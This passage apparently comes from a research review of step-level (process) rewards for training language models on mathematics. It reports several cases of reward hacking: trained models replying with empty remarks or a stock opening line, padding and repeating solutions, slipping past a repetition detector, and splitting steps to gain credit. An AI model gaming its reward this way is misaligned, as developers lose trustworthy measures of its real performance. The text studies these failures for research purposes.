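The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the diagnosis that summing step scores is a primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs. But *Logs of PURE*, the team's own training notes, reports that training with summed scores was also stable when the team supplied answers to all 8,000 problems instead of 800. It averaged 51.2%, about the same as training with the minimum step score and all the answers (50.9%). However, Gao and colleagues also rewarded right answers throughout, and their training still failed. The balance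 between step and answer rewards probably matters, as does whether a useless step can score above zero.

### Can step scores replace the answer key?

Step rewards would be most valuable for problems without an answer key. Training on step scores alone did well in the table above, but the table shows only the best saved version of each model. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used only the PRM. In one run, accuracy fell sharply at update 270 while the PRM's scores rose. The model had started to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it can give a harmless remark a high score even if no solution follows.

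Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got similar results when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems using only PRM scores as the reward. One PRM, a Skywork model, estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, they used the lowest step score. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the model wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

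To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average PRM score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the increase therefore came from wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much improvement in problem-solving, because accuracy hardly changed. This was a severe test. AIME is very hard for such a small model, so there were few right solutions to reward, and training included no answer reward to correct the PRM.

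Step rewards can work well with only a few known answers. In *Logs of PURE*, step rewards plus answers to 80 of the 8,000 problems gave an average of 48.3%, the same as answer rewards on all 8,000. This comparison doesn't count the human step labels used to train the PRM.

Answer rewards can also miss faults in a solution. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, training stayed stable for about 360 updates. The model then began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer check marked correct, and training collapsed within five more updates. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model repeated itself in ways their detector missed.

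### Rewarding progress

A reward for progress gives no credit to useless steps, but it matters which model is used to measure progress. Setlur and colleagues point out that using the generator's own success rate adds nothing to outcome training, because the standard algorithm already credits each step according to how much it changes the generator's chance of success.

They therefore measure progress with a second model, a helper whose success rate differs between good and bad steps. When they used raw success probabilities from strong helpers as the reward, the generator learned only to rephrase the question. A strong model can still solve the problem from a rephrased question, so the useless step gets a high score.

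With a suitable helper, progress rewards made Gemma generators of 2 and 9 billion parameters over 7% more accurate than outcome rewards alone did. The generators also needed only about a sixth of the training to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter helper worked best for both generators, even though each soon became better at the problems than the helper.

The trained generator was also more likely to find at least one right answer in up to 128 attempts. Outcome training discourages every step in a failed solution, including the useful ones, whereas progress rewards encourage useful steps even when the solution fails. The generator therefore keeps producing approaches that might work in another attempt.

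### Updating the verifier during training

A fixed verifier becomes outdated as the generator changes. Collecting new step labels after every update would be too expensive, so Cui and colleagues use a verifier that learns step rewards from answers alone. Their method, PRIME, builds on work by Yuan and colleagues, who used such verifiers to choose among solutions.

The verifier is a language model that starts as a copy of the generator, and a second copy stays unchanged as a reference. The reward for each piece of text compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

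reward = β × ln(verifier's probability / reference's probability)

With β = 0.05, as in their experiments, a word gets a reward of about +0.035 if the verifier assigns it twice the probability that the reference does, and about −0.035 if the verifier assigns it half. Training adjusts the verifier so that these rewards add up to a high total for right solutions and a low total for wrong ones. After each batch, the verifier trains on the generator's latest solutions, whose answers a program has already checked, so nobody has to decide where a step begins or whether it is correct.

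After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for answer rewards alone. It had reached 36.8% after 80 updates. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME reduced the number of sampled solutions needed by a factor of 2.5. They found that updating the verifier was essential, and that starting it from a copy of the generator worked better than starting it from a PRM trained in advance.

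PRIME needs an answer key throughout, so it doesn't extend training to problems without one. Its rewards also don't measure whether a step is valid, so a false step that usually accompanies right answers can earn a positive reward.

### Crediting the good part of a failed solution

Answer-only training treats every step of a wrong solution as wrong, even though much of the solution may be sound. Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions collected during training in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026). In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and this correct part made up 34% of the steps on average.

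They also tested whether these beginnings were useful. On eight of the AIME 2025 problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, at least one continuation of a good beginning reached the right answer. The extra tries could also explain this, since continuing up to 32 beginnings 32 times each gives the model as many as 1,024 more attempts.

Their method uses a PRM only to find the first error. A right solution gets a credit of 1, the good part of a wrong solution gets 0.5, and the rest gets 0. The method then subtracts the average credit for the group. Suppose the generator makes four attempts at a problem, and the good part of every wrong attempt is a third of its length. Leaving out the rescaling that some methods add, the credits are:

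| Part of the solution | Answer rewards, one of four right | Good-prefix rewards, one of four right | Answer rewards, none right | Good-prefix rewards, none right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +0.75 | +0.63 | – | – |
| Wrong solution, before the error | −0.25 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Wrong solution, from the error on | −0.25 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.17 |

Good-prefix rewards still distinguish an attempt's correct early steps from its faulty later ones when every attempt fails, as the step scores for Lean proofs did. But if most attempts succeed, the reward for the good part of a failed attempt can fall below the average, which would give those steps negative credit. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues therefore never let that credit go below zero.

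The generator learned to exploit this reward too. The PRM scored each piece of text that the generator had labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The generator could split a long faulty step into many short ones, so that more of the text came before the error and received credit. Liu and colleagues fixed this by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the error, about as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy.

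They compared the method with GRPO, a common way to train on answer rewards. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. It also includes a method that averages the PRM's scores and combines the result with the answer reward.

| Model | GRPO | Averaged step scores plus answers | Good-prefix rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
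| Qwen3-4B, without long thinking | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Finding the first error helped all three models, but averaging the step scores hurt them. An average can still reward a solution for extra easy steps, whereas benchmarks such as ProcessBench directly test the ability to locate the first error.

### Does answer-only training already credit steps?

GRPO compares each solution's result with the group's average and gives every word in that solution the same credit. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that a common version of it still credits individual steps when solutions share the same opening text.

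Suppose a group has six solutions and three of them begin identically. One of these three is right, as are two of the other three, so half the group is right. Leaving out GRPO's rescaling, each right solution gets +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The shared opening belongs to one right solution and two wrong ones, so its total credit is

0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5

Treating the opening as a step gives the same number. Solutions that begin this way succeed a third of the time, 0.167 below the group's average, and the opening occurs three times, so the total is 3 × −0.167 = −0.5. GRPO has in effect estimated the opening's prefix success probability from the solutions that contain it, like a small-scale version of Monte Carlo labelling.

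When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using groups of six solutions, at least two solutions shared a beginning in 99.8% of the groups. Two solutions count as sharing a beginning even if only their first few words match, so this figure doesn't show that most steps got their own credit. Once a solution differs from all the others, the rest of it gets credit based only on that solution's answer. The overlap grew as training made the solutions more alike.

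The paper also identifies a flaw in GRPO. In the example, GRPO lowers the probability of the shared opening three times, even though that opening led to a correct solution. A bad start to training can therefore make the generator abandon a promising approach, while a common opening with good results can crowd out alternatives. The paper corrects this by dividing the credit for each stretch of text by the number of solutions that share it.

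The corrected version scored higher than ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. On average, it reached its best accuracy on held-out problems in less than half as many updates. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and some of the tests were very small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the result suggests that scoring answers alone can provide some of the benefits people hope to get from step rewards, with almost no extra computation.

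### Better answers, faster learning or better steps?

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the closest to an equal-compute test. Running the PRM made each update take about 10% longer, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.9 points. A fully equal test would give GRPO 10% more updates and count the compute used to train the PRM.

The evidence for faster learning is stronger. If the 10% overhead also applied to Cheng and colleagues' training, reaching the same accuracy in 30% of the updates would take about a third of the computation. Training the PRM would reduce this saving, but a developer could spread the computation for that training over several generators if the PRM worked on all of them.

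Faster early learning doesn't always lead to a much better model. When Cheng and colleagues ran the finished PRIME model on their five mathematics tests, it averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.3% for their own model, which was trained from the same base on answer rewards alone. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and preparation, but this 0.6-point gap is much smaller than the four-point gap between PRIME and answer rewards after 240 updates.

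On problems where nearly every attempt fails, step rewards may help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss, as well as save time. Answer-only training gives the model nothing to learn from as long as every attempt fails. With good-prefix rewards, the chance that the 8-billion-parameter model solved an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. Setlur and colleagues also found that their trained generator solved hard problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts. Neither result shows that answer-only training would never solve these problems.

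All these experiments used generators with at most 9 billion parameters, and their main results are scores for final answers, which show little about whether the steps became more valid. The clearest evidence on that comes from training that rewarded checkable claims directly, as with the chess models, whose analysis improved far more than their moves. Rewarding progress or text associated with right answers does not directly reward valid steps, so a developer who wants sound arguments still has to check the steps after training.
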